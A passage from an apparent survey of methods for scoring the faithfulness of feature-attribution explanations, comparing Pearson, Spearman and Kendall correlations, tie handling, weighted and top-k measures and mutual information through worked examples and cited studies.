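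Switching to log-odds, or to any other increasing transformation of the output, does not help. Feature 1 has no effect when feature 2 is present and a large effect when feature 2 is absent. A transformation can change the size of the large effect, but the zero effect stays zero. By the proof of Proposition 4, no list of one number per feature can match all these effects.

Saturation and redundancy are still related, because the first part of the model's output can be written as min(1, x₁ + x₂), a capped sum of evidence. If every feature passed through one smooth, strictly increasing curve, inverting the curve would restore a perfect score. That does not work here because the cap is flat above 1, so it cannot be inverted there, and feature 3 does not pass through it.

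Saturation in the probabilities also makes the features interact. From a logit of 8, removing the feature worth 4 lowers the probability by 0.018, and removing the feature worth 5 lowers it by 0.047. Removing both lowers it by 0.73, about 11 times the sum of the separate drops. This interaction exists only on the probability scale, so converting to log-odds removes it. Neural networks can also saturate before their final step, and measuring logits does not remove that earlier saturation. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* examines saturation in logits and treats the conversion to probabilities as a source of further saturation.

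Neighbouring pixels in an image are often redundant in this way. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey patches of several sizes, and the attributions focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructed an image with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the same prediction. Extremal Perturbation, an attribution method that searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, tended to credit only one patch, as in the last row of the table. Guided Backpropagation credited both, but it also credited features that had no effect, so this result doesn't show that it divides credit fairly.

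How much redundancy matters depends on the data. In a study of time-series forecasting, *TempShap* (2026) built a data set in which two features were equally noisy copies of one signal and six others were noise. Removing one feature at a time credited the pair with about half of its joint value. In a separate test, the study deleted entries in order of importance. On weather data with many redundant features, the drop in performance levelled off under the one-at-a-time ranking but continued under a ranking based on Shapley values. On a data set with one dominant feature, all the methods nearly tied.

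Some redundant features lower the score only slightly. *MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which a signal passes from feature 1 to feature 2, then to feature 3 and then to the outcome, picking up noise at each step. Features 1 and 2 add nothing once feature 3 is known, yet their Shapley values are 1/3 and 5/6, against 11/6 for feature 3. These values measure the variance each feature explains across a data set, not its contribution to one prediction. The losses from removing one feature at a time are 0, 0 and 1, so r is 0.94. The score stays high because the feature with the largest Shapley value is also the only one that causes a loss when removed alone.

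### Signed attributions and absolute changes

The tester's own calculations can create a non-linear relation. Suppose five features have exact attributions of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the tester records only the size of each prediction change, which gives 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. Plotted against each other, these values form a V, because large negative and large positive attributions both correspond to large changes. Pearson and Spearman correlation are therefore both 0. If the tester also takes the absolute values of the attributions, the V becomes a straight line and both correlations rise to 1.

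The mistake of comparing signed attributions with absolute changes is easier to miss when most attributions have the same sign. For example, if attributions of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 exactly match the signed changes, their Pearson correlation with the absolute changes is still 0.83. A tester who sees that value may blame the explanation or the model for an error in the comparison.

When the tester removes several features together, they should add the signed attributions before taking the absolute value. Features worth 2 and −2 cancel, so removing both leaves the output unchanged, but their absolute attributions add up to 4. Across all ten pairs of five features worth −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, correlating the absolute changes in output with the sums of absolute attributions gives an r of 0.04. Using the absolute values of the signed sums instead gives an r of 1.

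Papers don't always make the sign convention clear. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the most important features are removed. Subhash and colleagues give a formula with an absolute value, while Shanklin and colleagues use the signed drop. For comprehensiveness itself, the difference matters only when a removal raises the output. But anyone who correlates the absolute version with signed attributions gets a V-shaped relationship. Spearman monotonicity, which Subhash and colleagues also describe, avoids this by comparing absolute attributions with an expected loss between the original and altered outputs.

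Dropping the signs on both sides removes the distinction between features that supported the prediction and features that opposed it, so an explanation with every sign reversed would get the same score. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored size and direction separately and found that the two scores can differ. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They trained a linear classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and used Shapley values to attribute the classifier's output. They then increased each of 116 features inside the language model and measured how much the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

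The Shapley values had a Spearman correlation of 0.256 with the effects when both were unsigned, but −0.054, indistinguishable from zero, when both were signed. The classifier's weights showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.096 unsigned and 0.410 signed. A single score based on absolute values would have ranked the Shapley values higher and hidden their failure to predict direction. The low correlations are not entirely due to the attributions, because the attributions explain the classifier, while the effects come from the language model.

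### Testing the case against Pearson correlation

The argument against using Pearson correlation has three premises: faithful attributions can have a non-linear relation to prediction changes, r is lower for such attributions, and scoring them lower is a mistake.

The logit example supports the first premise because its attributions are exact even though the relation is curved. But they are exact only for logits, because drops in probability are not additive. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that attributions are meaningful only relative to assumptions such as what they explain and which reference they use. Whether an explanation is faithful to the model despite a curved relation therefore depends on which output it was meant to explain.

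Non-linear responses can lower Pearson's r, but the size of the drop varies. With attributions from 1 to 5, saturation at high confidence never takes r below about 0.89, whereas interaction between features can take it to −1. A low score is therefore weak evidence of saturation unless the tester has checked for other causes. Repeating the calculation in log-odds is a simple check. If r rises close to 1, the curve relating log-odds to probability caused the low score. If r stays low, the likely causes are interaction, mismatched signs or poor attributions.

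The third premise is the most doubtful, because it depends on how a reader interprets the attributions. A reader can treat them as forecasts of prediction changes or as an order of importance. Shanklin and colleagues describe a third reading, in which the attributions only identify the top few features. The designer of a faithfulness test has to choose one of these readings before deciding what counts as an error.

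On their account, scores that disagree usually measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity with different accuracy. Three choices define a score: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what to assess in each comparison, and how to combine the results. Pearson correlation is one way to combine the results. Replacing it changes nothing in the redundant-feature example because the problem there comes from the choice of altered inputs, whereas the V comes from the choice of what to assess in each comparison.

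The penalty for saturation is deserved if the reader wants to predict how much the probability will drop. Given attributions of 1 and 5, that reader would expect the second removal to lower the probability five times as much as the first. From a logit of 8, it lowers the probability 82 times as much, and a perfect score would not reflect that difference. If the reader wants to predict changes in log-odds instead, the attributions are right and the tester should have measured log-odds, as Nguyen's rule requires.

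If the reader wants only an order of importance, the penalty is a mistake, because the attributions rank the five features correctly and the reader doesn't use the distances between them. Subhash and colleagues similarly distinguish scores that test whether more important features cause larger changes from scores that require the attributions to equal the changes. They also warn that an order of individual features cannot represent a group that matters only in combination. In the redundant-feature example, the Shapley values rank features 1 and 2 above feature 3, but removing feature 3 alone has the largest effect. The values therefore rank the single-removal effects wrongly, and the score of −1 is correct. They may still be a reasonable division of the total output, but single removals are the wrong test of that.

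Selecting a set of features raises a different problem, because Pearson and Spearman correlation both count features outside the set. On the four-feature model used earlier, Shanklin and colleagues compare explanations P and Q with a third, which assigns attributions of 2, 1, 4 and 3. Removing the third explanation's top two features lowers the output by 19, compared with 15 for Q's and 14 for P's. On single-feature removals, however, its Pearson correlation is −0.36 and its Spearman correlation is −0.60, while P scores 1 on both. If the selected features must instead be sufficient by themselves, Q does best, because keeping only its top two features preserves an output of 7, compared with 6 for the third explanation and 1 for P.

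Six of the eight scores that Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct use the attributions only to rank features or select a set of them. The other two, infidelity and faithfulness correlation, use the values themselves. Replacing Pearson with Spearman in faithfulness correlation therefore makes the score less sensitive to curvature in the model's response, but it also changes what the score requires of an explanation.

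The choice of reading should depend on how people will use the explanation. For the loan notices discussed earlier, US rules do not require the creditor to describe how or why each reason counted against the applicant, so a test of exact amounts is hard to justify for the notice itself. The rules do not settle how to treat interactions. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is adverse, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a test of individual corrections would credit neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice are relevant to this choice but not enough to determine it.

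A bar chart with numbers on it leads readers to compare amounts, so a developer who publishes one cannot fairly dismiss a low Pearson correlation by saying that the chart was meant to show only the order. The developer should also decide how the explanation is meant to be read before computing the scores. An explanation that fails the test for one reading may well pass the test for another, so choosing afterwards could excuse almost any result.

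## What rank correlation adds and loses

A tester who treats attributions as a ranking of importance can ignore the distances between values and compare only their order. Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau both do this, but they penalise ranking errors differently.

For Spearman correlation, the tester ranks the m attribution sums from largest to smallest, ranks the m prediction changes the same way, and computes the Pearson correlation of the two sets of ranks. Without ties, this simplifies to

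ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / ( m(m² − 1) ),

where dⱼ is the difference between the two ranks of removal j.

Kendall's tau compares the removals two at a time. Two removals are concordant if the one with the larger attribution sum also has the larger prediction change, and discordant if it has the smaller one. With N_c concordant and N_d discordant pairs,

τ = (N_c − N_d) / ( m(m − 1)/2 ).

Explanation Q from the first table gives the four features attributions of 2, 4, 3 and 1, while the single-feature changes are 12, 3, 2 and 1. The rank differences are 2, −1, −1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.40. Four of the six feature pairs are concordant and two are discordant, so τ = 0.33. Both discordant pairs include feature 1.

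Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of m items lowers Kendall's tau (m + 1)/3 times as much as it lowers Spearman correlation. Moving one item from the top to the bottom lowers Spearman correlation more, by 6/(m + 1) against 4/m for tau, because Spearman correlation squares the rank differences. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which measures how stable explanations are when the input changes slightly, chooses between the coefficients on these grounds, using tau for individual explanations, where single swaps matter, and Spearman correlation for overall trends.

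In Spearman correlation, tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy, so two values tied for second place both get 2.5. The shortcut formula is then no longer exact, so the tester applies the Pearson formula to the ranks. For tau, a tied pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) describes Kendall's 1945 correction, which replaces tau's denominator with √(U₁U₂), where U₁ and U₂ are the numbers of untied pairs in the two lists. In the earlier example of redundant features, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 and the single-removal changes are 0, 0 and 0.3. The corrected tau is −1, and the uncorrected tau is −0.67. If all the values in one list are equal, Spearman correlation and the corrected tau are undefined, as r is.

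### Protection from curves and extreme values

Neither rank coefficient changes if the tester applies a strictly increasing function to the attribution sums or to the prediction changes, so for a single input, the saturation that lowered r in the previous section leaves both at 1.

Ranking also limits the influence of extreme values. If the change for feature 1 in the example were 1,200 instead of 12, r for explanation Q would fall from −0.10 to −0.26, but ρ and τ would stay the same. With 100 removals in perfect order, one misplaced removal can lower ρ only to 0.94 and τ only to 0.96, while one sufficiently extreme pair can bring r close to −1.

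Rank correlation gets this protection by discarding magnitudes. Attributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1 get a perfect score against changes of 12, 3, 2 and 1, and so do attributions of 1,000, 3, 2 and 1.

### Monotonicity, a score based on expected loss

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, treat a feature as important if not knowing its value would make the prediction much less accurate. For each feature, they hold the others fixed, vary that feature over its possible values, and average a loss that measures how far the outputs fall from the original prediction. Their faithfulness score, monotonicity, is the Spearman correlation between the absolute attributions and these expected losses. It doesn't require a single baseline, but the tester has to choose a loss function and a probability distribution for the feature's values.

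They tested it on a function with a known formula,

f(x) = ⅔ e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ sin(x₂) + x₂,

at the point (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86). The last two variables, x₄ and x₅, have no effect. The table shows the expected losses under squared loss and uniformly distributed inputs, which reproduce the published scores, along with the absolute attributions from three methods. Saliency is the slope of the output with respect to each variable.

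| Variable | Expected loss | Saliency | Input × Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 0.51 | 1.37 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| x₁ | 0.18 | 1.37 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| x₃ | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| x₂ | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| x₄ and x₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Monotonicity** | | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| **Without x₄ and x₅** | | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.40 |

Random attributions scored 0.12. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that Integrated Gradients is less faithful here because it ranks x₀ below x₂ and x₃, although not knowing x₀ would cause the largest error.

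The last row of the table weakens that comparison. All three methods correctly give the two inactive variables zero, and this agreement raises every score. Integrated Gradients orders the four variables that matter worse than chance would on average, yet its published score of 0.59 looks moderately good. The Spearman correlation of a random order with a fixed one also has a standard deviation of 1/√(m − 1), which is 0.45 for only m = 6 variables, so even 0.59 is not far outside the range of chance.

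The result also depends on how importance is defined. Suppose the tester sets one active variable at a time to zero and compares signed attributions with signed changes. Input × Gradient then scores 1, the slope scores 0.95 and Integrated Gradients scores 0.80. Integrated Gradients divides up the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. That difference is not the expected loss, so a low monotonicity score is weak evidence that the method divides it up badly.

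The methods ranked differently in a second test, in which a network classified a news excerpt by topic. Saliency's rank correlation fell to 0.00, while Input × Gradient scored 0.35 and Integrated Gradients 0.20. Yet Integrated Gradients had to keep only 6 words fixed to hold the expected loss below a set tolerance, compared with 13 for Input × Gradient and 17 for Saliency. When the experimenters replaced all the other words at random, the prediction stayed the same 75% to 77% of the time for each method. They infer that Integrated Gradients had found the most important group of words without accurately ranking the individual words. This is only one excerpt, but it illustrates how a method with a low rank correlation can still select a useful set of words.

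### A rank score from software testing

Metamorphic testing is used on software whose correct output is unknown. It checks whether the outputs change as expected when the inputs change. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) applied it to the explanation methods SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the explained model's outputs around one input. They shifted each feature by the same amount and calculated the Spearman correlation between absolute attributions and absolute changes in the output, averaged over 50 test inputs.

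They used two data sets, one of Californian house prices with 8 features and one of wine quality ratings with 11. They trained 85 models on each and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, leaving 16 for housing and 27 for wine. The table gives the averages, together with the failure rates on two related tests.

| Test | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
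| Spearman correlation | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Top feature fails to move the output more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Top two features' effects not in proportion to their attributions | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions had a correlation of about 0, so both methods provide information about the order of the effects. The lower values for wine are consistent with the difficulty of ranking 11 correlated chemical measurements.

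Spieker and colleagues read the last row as evidence that attribution magnitudes are poorly calibrated even when the order is right. That would favour a rank coefficient, since explanations with a useful order would get low scores if effects had to be proportional to attributions. But the two failure rates are not directly comparable, because distinguishing the top feature from the bottom one is much easier than matching a ratio between the top two, and the pass rate for proportionality depends on the tolerance. The test also shifts features by equal amounts instead of replacing them with a baseline, so it measures local sensitivity, which may favour LIME over Shapley values.

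The paper acknowledges that its rank score is sensitive to ties. Ties are likely here because every model that passed the error threshold is a tree or boosting model. A decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's split points, so a small shift in a feature can leave the prediction unchanged.

### When near-zero attributions decide the score

A rank coefficient counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) illustrates this with a list of features labelled a to z. Swapping a and b lowers tau and Spearman correlation by the same amount as swapping y and z, although the first swap changes which feature the explanation ranks first.

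In a long text, most words may have attributions close to zero, and the ranking of these small attributions can then determine the score. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives an example using the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two explanation methods assign the following importance to its words in a sentiment prediction.

| Method | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great |
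|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Both methods attribute the prediction mostly to "great", but they rank the other six words in reverse order. This makes 15 of the 21 word pairs discordant, so tau is −0.43. Spearman correlation is −0.25, while Pearson's r is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues conclude that Pearson correlation is the better measure, because the size of the attributions matters more than their exact order.

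The r of 0.99 in this example depends on one word, "great". Without it, each of B's values is 0.07 minus A's, so r is −1. With it, r would stay above 0.99 for any order of the other six words. The coefficient therefore reflects little besides the methods' agreement about "great". A high r is appropriate if differences of a few hundredths are noise, but it misleads a reader who wants to know which of the minor words had more influence.

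In a faithfulness test, a dominant feature has more weight in a rank coefficient, and the tail has less, when the tester removes groups of words instead of single words. Suppose that B's values are the true effects in an additive model and A's are the attributions under test. Removing one word at a time gives the coefficients above. Now suppose the tester removes every possible group of three words. Of the 35 groups, 15 contain "great" and 20 don't, and every pair with one group of each kind is concordant. Spearman correlation rises from −0.25 to 0.48 and tau from −0.43 to 0.05, while r remains 0.99, even though the explanation is the same.

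### Comparisons between explanation methods

Jukić and colleagues then compared the coefficients on real models. They trained a recurrent network and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on four text classification data sets, and measured how well four attribution methods (DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and a SHAP variant of each) agreed with one another. The table shows the average agreement over all pairs of methods and five training runs.

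| Data set | Recurrent network, τ | Recurrent network, r | DistilBERT, τ | DistilBERT, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective snippets | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Short film review excerpts (SST) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Types of question | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Pearson correlation (r) is higher than Kendall's tau in every row. The paper takes this as a sign that tau harshly penalises small differences between words of similar importance, and that r is the better estimate of agreement.

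A coefficient that gives higher values isn't necessarily a better measure of agreement, since one that always returned 1 would give the highest values. Tau and r are also on different scales. For two normally distributed quantities, τ = (2/π) arcsin r, so an r of 0.87 corresponds to a tau of 0.67 even if the small values cause no special problem. On the recurrent network, Integrated Gradients and its SHAP variant had an r of 0.87 and a tau of 0.70 on the short excerpts, so the difference in scale can explain the whole gap. On the full reviews, r was 0.94, which corresponds to a tau of 0.78, but the measured tau was only 0.68. The formula is only a rough guide because attributions are not normally distributed, but the shortfall on the longer texts fits the claim that many unimportant words lower tau.

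The choice of coefficient did affect one of the paper's other comparisons, which tested two training techniques that make a network's internal representations of different words less alike. On the full film reviews, one technique, called conicity, improved the recurrent network's average agreement as measured by tau (from 0.47 to 0.52) but worsened it as measured by r (from 0.72 to 0.64).

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) advises against judging explanations by their rank correlation with other explanations. Many language models compute attention weights, which determine how strongly each word feeds into the model's representation of the text. Some researchers treat these weights as an explanation and judge them by their rank correlation with established attribution methods. Neely and colleagues compared attention with five such methods on five data sets,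 using 500 examples for each of three trained copies of each model. On DistilBERT, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between attention and the other methods ranged from 0.05 to 0.27.

They give three reasons to stop using agreement between rankings as a test. First, the established methods barely agree with one another on DistilBERT either, so it is hard to fault attention for failing to match them. Even two versions of SHAP that approximate the same values had an average tau of only 0.04 to 0.18. Second, explanations that look alike can have unrelated rankings. In one film review excerpt, the heat maps highlighted roughly the same words, but the average tau was 0.01. Third, the test assumes that one ideal ranking exists, although several may describe the model equally well.

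Only the second reason is specific to rank coefficients. Neely and colleagues report in a footnote that Pearson and Spearman correlations gave similar results, so a different coefficient would not have fixed the comparison. Jukić and colleagues' DistilBERT results are compatible with this, since an average r of 0.28 to 0.36 is higher than the corresponding tau but still low. Neely and colleagues recommend instead having people check whether explanations match their intuition, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

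Both papers study agreement between explanation methods, and neither compares the coefficients with measured prediction changes. Methods can agree because they share calculations. DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant had a tau and an r of 1.00 on the recurrent network, but this does not show whether either is faithful. Jukić and colleagues concede that using agreement as evidence of faithfulness assumes that most methods are close to the truth, an assumption they say they cannot verify.

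Xie and Al-Moubayed tested that assumption in the language-model experiment described earlier. For a small neural network trained on the same 116 features, three attribution methods had Spearman correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects. Methods can therefore agree strongly with one another while agreeing only weakly with the model. Unimportant features can distort the rankings used in faithfulness scores too, but the comparisons on text classifiers don't show how often this changes the conclusion about faithfulness.

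### Features tied at zero

Exact zeros are common in explanations of models that use only some of their features. If both lists contain zeros for the same features, the shared ties raise the score. Suppose that k of m features have nonzero absolute attributions and effects, with no ties among them, and that the other t = m − k features are zero in both lists. If the Spearman correlation among the k features is ρ_k, the correlation over all m is

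ρ = 1 − (1 − ρ_k)(k³ − k) / ( (m³ − m) − (t³ − t) ).

With 20 active features out of 100, ranking the active ones in random order (ρ_k = 0) gives a score of 0.98, and ranking them in reverse gives 0.97. The score then shows little more than that the explanation identified the inactive features.

Xie and Al-Moubayed avoid this by correlating only features with nonzero scores. They argue that a correlation over the full set would measure agreement about which features the classifier had excluded instead of how important the rest were. In one of their comparisons, 1,301 of 32,768 features had nonzero weights. By the formula above, even a random order of those 1,301 would have scored more than 0.999 over the full set.

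Dropping the zeros ignores whether an explanation correctly gives no credit to features without effect. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure this separately by counting the features that have a zero attribution but a nonzero effect, or the reverse. Reporting that count next to a correlation over the active features distinguishes this ability from how well the attributions track the active features' effects.

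Zeros that appear in only one of the lists can lower the score instead. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared attributions calculated for one sentence with attributions averaged over 2,000 sentences, testing both against the effect of switching each feature off. A feature that matters on average is often inactive in a particular sentence, where switching it off has no effect. Many features therefore have a nonzero averaged attribution but an effect of exactly zero. The table shows the mean Spearman correlation between attribution size and effect size over 100 sentences.

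| Classifier and features compared | Attributions for the sentence | Averaged attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 |
| Linear, active features only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Small neural network, all candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| Small neural network, active features only | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Removing the inactive features reverses the order of the two explanations for both classifiers, although the difference for the linear classifier could be due to chance. The sentence-level attributions had scored higher mainly because they reflect which features are active, which is useful to know but different from ranking the active features correctly. Large blocks of ties also make Spearman correlation less reliable for individual neurons that are rarely active.

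Near-ties are harder to handle. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which ranks the columns of a database by their importance to a model, notes that scores can be practically identical without being exactly equal. Averaging ranks does not help with such scores, because unequal values still get different ranks. A tester can treat differences below some tolerance as ties, but the choice of tolerance can determine the result. In the seven-word example, a tolerance of 0.05 ties the six minor words in both lists and raises the Spearman correlation from −0.25 to 1.

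### Giving more weight to the top

Another remedy keeps the whole ranking but gives more weight to disagreements near the top. Vigna developed a weighted version of tau that does this, after comparing measures of how central each page is in the network of links on English Wikipedia. The number of incoming links and PageRank, a score that also accounts for the importance of the linking pages, gave similar lists of the top 20 pages, but their tau was only 0.75. Among pages with one or two incoming links, it was 0.31. Small differences in the order of millions of obscure pages had lowered the overall value.

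Tau can also be high when two lists disagree about the most important items, because agreement further down the lists raises it. Two related measures, closeness and harmonic centrality, shared none of their top 20 pages, and closeness put obscure villages and lists of politicians at the top. Their tau was still 0.92, the highest of any pair, because they ordered the great majority of pages almost identically.

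The weighted version of Kendall's tau gives each pair of items a weight and still allows ties. One simple weight is the sum of the reciprocals of the two items' ranks, so the first and second items have a pair weight of 1.5, and the sixth and seventh have a pair weight of 0.31. In the seven-word example, this raises tau from −0.43 to −0.02. For Spearman correlation, the tester can replace each rank i with a Savage score, 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/m, where m is the number of items. These scores spread out the top ranks and compress the bottom ones, which raises the correlation from −0.25 to 0.37. Both results are still far below the Pearson correlation of 0.99 because neither measure accounts for how much larger the attribution for "great" is than the rest.

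The weights can also come from the attributions. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) compares explanations using weighted versions of Kendall's and Spearman's measures, with normalised attributions as the weights. Magnitudes affect how much a difference in order adds to the distance, but two explanations with the same order have a distance of zero even if their weights differ.

In a faithfulness test, the exact weights matter less than whether they favor the features with the highest attributions or those with the largest prediction changes. Suppose an explanation ranks five features, but removing the fifth has the largest effect and the other four follow in the stated order. Unweighted tau is 0.20. Reciprocal weights based on the attribution ranks raise it to 0.37, because the feature that the explanation ranked last gets little weight. Weights based on the ranks of the prediction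 changes lower it to −0.16. Weighting by the prediction changes is therefore better for detecting important features that an explanation missed.

### Comparing only the top features

Many explanations show a reader only a few features, and the tester can compare just those. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes several measures for comparing two explanations. As *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) summarises them, feature agreement is the share of the top k features that both explanations contain, and rank agreement counts only those that also have the same rank in both. Another measure compares the order of features the user selected in advance, such as salary and credit score. This avoids choosing k, but the user must know which features to ask about.

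The choice of cut-off, k, can change the score. In the seven-word example, feature agreement is 1 for k = 1, falls to 0.25 for k = 4, and returns to 1 when k covers all seven words. Neely and colleagues note that it is difficult to choose k systematically across models, tasks and data sets, and that attempts to do so have had mixed results. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* keeps the order within the top k and gives all the remaining items their average rank. It then adds up the absolute rank differences and converts the total to a score from 0 to 1. The order of items outside the top k therefore doesn't affect the score, but the choice of k still does.

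Stevens and De Smedt (2022), in *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*, added a top-ten measure to a rank-based faithfulness score because having many features tends to lower the rank correlation. The rank score is the Spearman correlation between an explanation's weights and each feature's permutation importance, which is how much the model's error grows when random values replace that feature across the data. On building permit application records with 389 features, logistic regression and a boosted tree model had almost the same rank score (0.47 and 0.45) but differed on the top-ten measure (2.83 and 1.41, where lower is better). The top-ten measure compares only how many of the top ten features belong to each of three broad types, so two lists with no features in common could still match perfectly.

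Restricting the comparison to the top-ranked features does not always improve agreement. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (2020) used rank-biased overlap to compare two methods for explaining tree models. This measure counts how many features two lists share at successive depths and gives more weight to the first positions. The median overlap was 0.77 for the full lists, 0.65 for the top five features and 0.61 for the top three. Part of the difference arises because full lists of the same features must eventually overlap completely, but the methods also disagreed about important features.

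Ignoring the lowest-ranked features is not always safe either. Spieker and colleagues shifted the features that SHAP and LIME had given almost no importance. On average, 26% to 33% of these features still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the set tolerance. Such a failure would not affect a top-k score, but it might affect a correlation over all the features.

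## What mutual information adds and loses

Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and Kendall's tau are high only when larger attribution sums go with larger prediction changes. Mutual information can also be high when the two are related in some other way, because it measures how much knowing the attribution sum A of a removal reduces uncertainty about the prediction change D.

Entropy is the measure of uncertainty. If D takes the value d with probability p(d), its entropy in bits is

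H(D) = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d).

A quantity that never varies has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that takes either of two values with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the entropy of D minus H(D | A), the average entropy that remains for someone who knows A:

I(A; D) = H(D) − H(D | A) = Σ p(a, d) log₂ [ p(a, d) / (p(a) p(d)) ].

Suppose a tester makes eight removals and records only whether each attribution sum is high or low and whether each prediction change is large or small.

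| | Large change | Small change |
|---|---|---|
| **High attribution sum** | 3 | 1 |
| **Low attribution sum** | 1 | 3 |

Half the changes are large, so H(D) is 1 bit. Three of the four removals with high sums have large changes, so the entropy of D given a high sum is 0.81 bits. It is the same given a low sum, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. If high and large count as 1 and low and small as 0, r is 0.5. Swapping the labels "high" and "low" changes r to −0.5 but leaves the mutual information at 0.19 bits.

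### Relations that correlation misses

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger note in *Estimating Mutual Information* that mutual information is zero if and only if the two quantities are independent. A correlation of zero does not establish independence. In the earlier V-shaped example, the exact attributions of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0 with the absolute prediction changes of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. If these five removals are the whole population and equally likely, the mutual information is 1.52 bits, which is the entire entropy of the absolute changes because each attribution determines its change. With signed changes, the mutual information would be 2.32 bits. The difference of 0.80 bits is the information about direction that the tester discarded by taking absolute values.

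In *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information*, Foster and Grassberger (2010) found relations in real data that rank correlation missed. They compared the activity of BCL6, a gene important in cancer, with that of 12,599 other genes under 336 conditions. Two of these genes had a Spearman correlation with BCL6 of less than 0.1 in absolute value, but a mutual information of more than 0.3 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Scatter plots suggested that the data mixed two populations of cells with very different properties. A faithfulness test could similarly pool inputs to which the model responds differently. High mutual information with a rank correlation near zero is therefore a reason to plot the pairs before concluding that the explanation is unfaithful.

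Mutual information also stays the same under any invertible transformation of either quantity, meaning one that never gives two different values the same result. When the quantities take finitely many values, the transformation only relabels them, so the probabilities in the formula do not change. For continuous quantities, Kraskov and colleagues show that a smooth invertible transformation multiplies the joint density and the product of the separate densities by the same factor, which cancels.

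For a single input to a two-class model, the tester can therefore record drops in either logits or probabilities without changing the mutual information. Spearman correlation shares this advantage only for increasing transformations. Neither score corrects for differences between inputs. In the earlier example of pooled removals, attributions of 1 to 5 occurred once for each of two inputs, and all ten prediction changes were different, so their entropy is 3.32 bits. Each attribution matches two possible changes, one from each input. Knowing the attribution therefore leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and the mutual information is 2.32 bits.

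### High scores for wrong attributions

Because of the same invariance, mutual information does not measure whether the attributions have the right signs or sizes. Multiplying every attribution by −1 is an invertible transformation, so an explanation and its opposite get the same mutual information. On the four single-feature removals in the first table, explanation P has an r of 1 and explanation Q has an r of −0.10, but both have a mutual information of 2 bits, as does every explanation that gives the four features four different numbers.

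In the example of redundant features, either feature 1 or feature 2 was enough to maintain most of the output, and feature 3 added 0.3. Removing each feature alone changes the output by 0, 0 and 0.3, and these changes have an entropy of ⅔ log₂ 1.5 + ⅓ log₂ 3, or 0.918 bits. The Shapley values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 determine the changes, since 0.5 always goes with no change and 0.3 with a change of 0.3. The mutual information between the values and the changes is therefore 0.918 bits, the maximum for these removals, although r is −1. The next table compares the Shapley values with the two other explanations from that example.

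| Explanation | Attributions | r, one removed | Bits, one removed | r, all seven removals | Bits, all seven removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | −1 | 0.918 | 0.86 | 1.84 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| One-sided credit | 1, 0, 0.3 | −0.23 | 0.918 | 0.55 | 1.27 |

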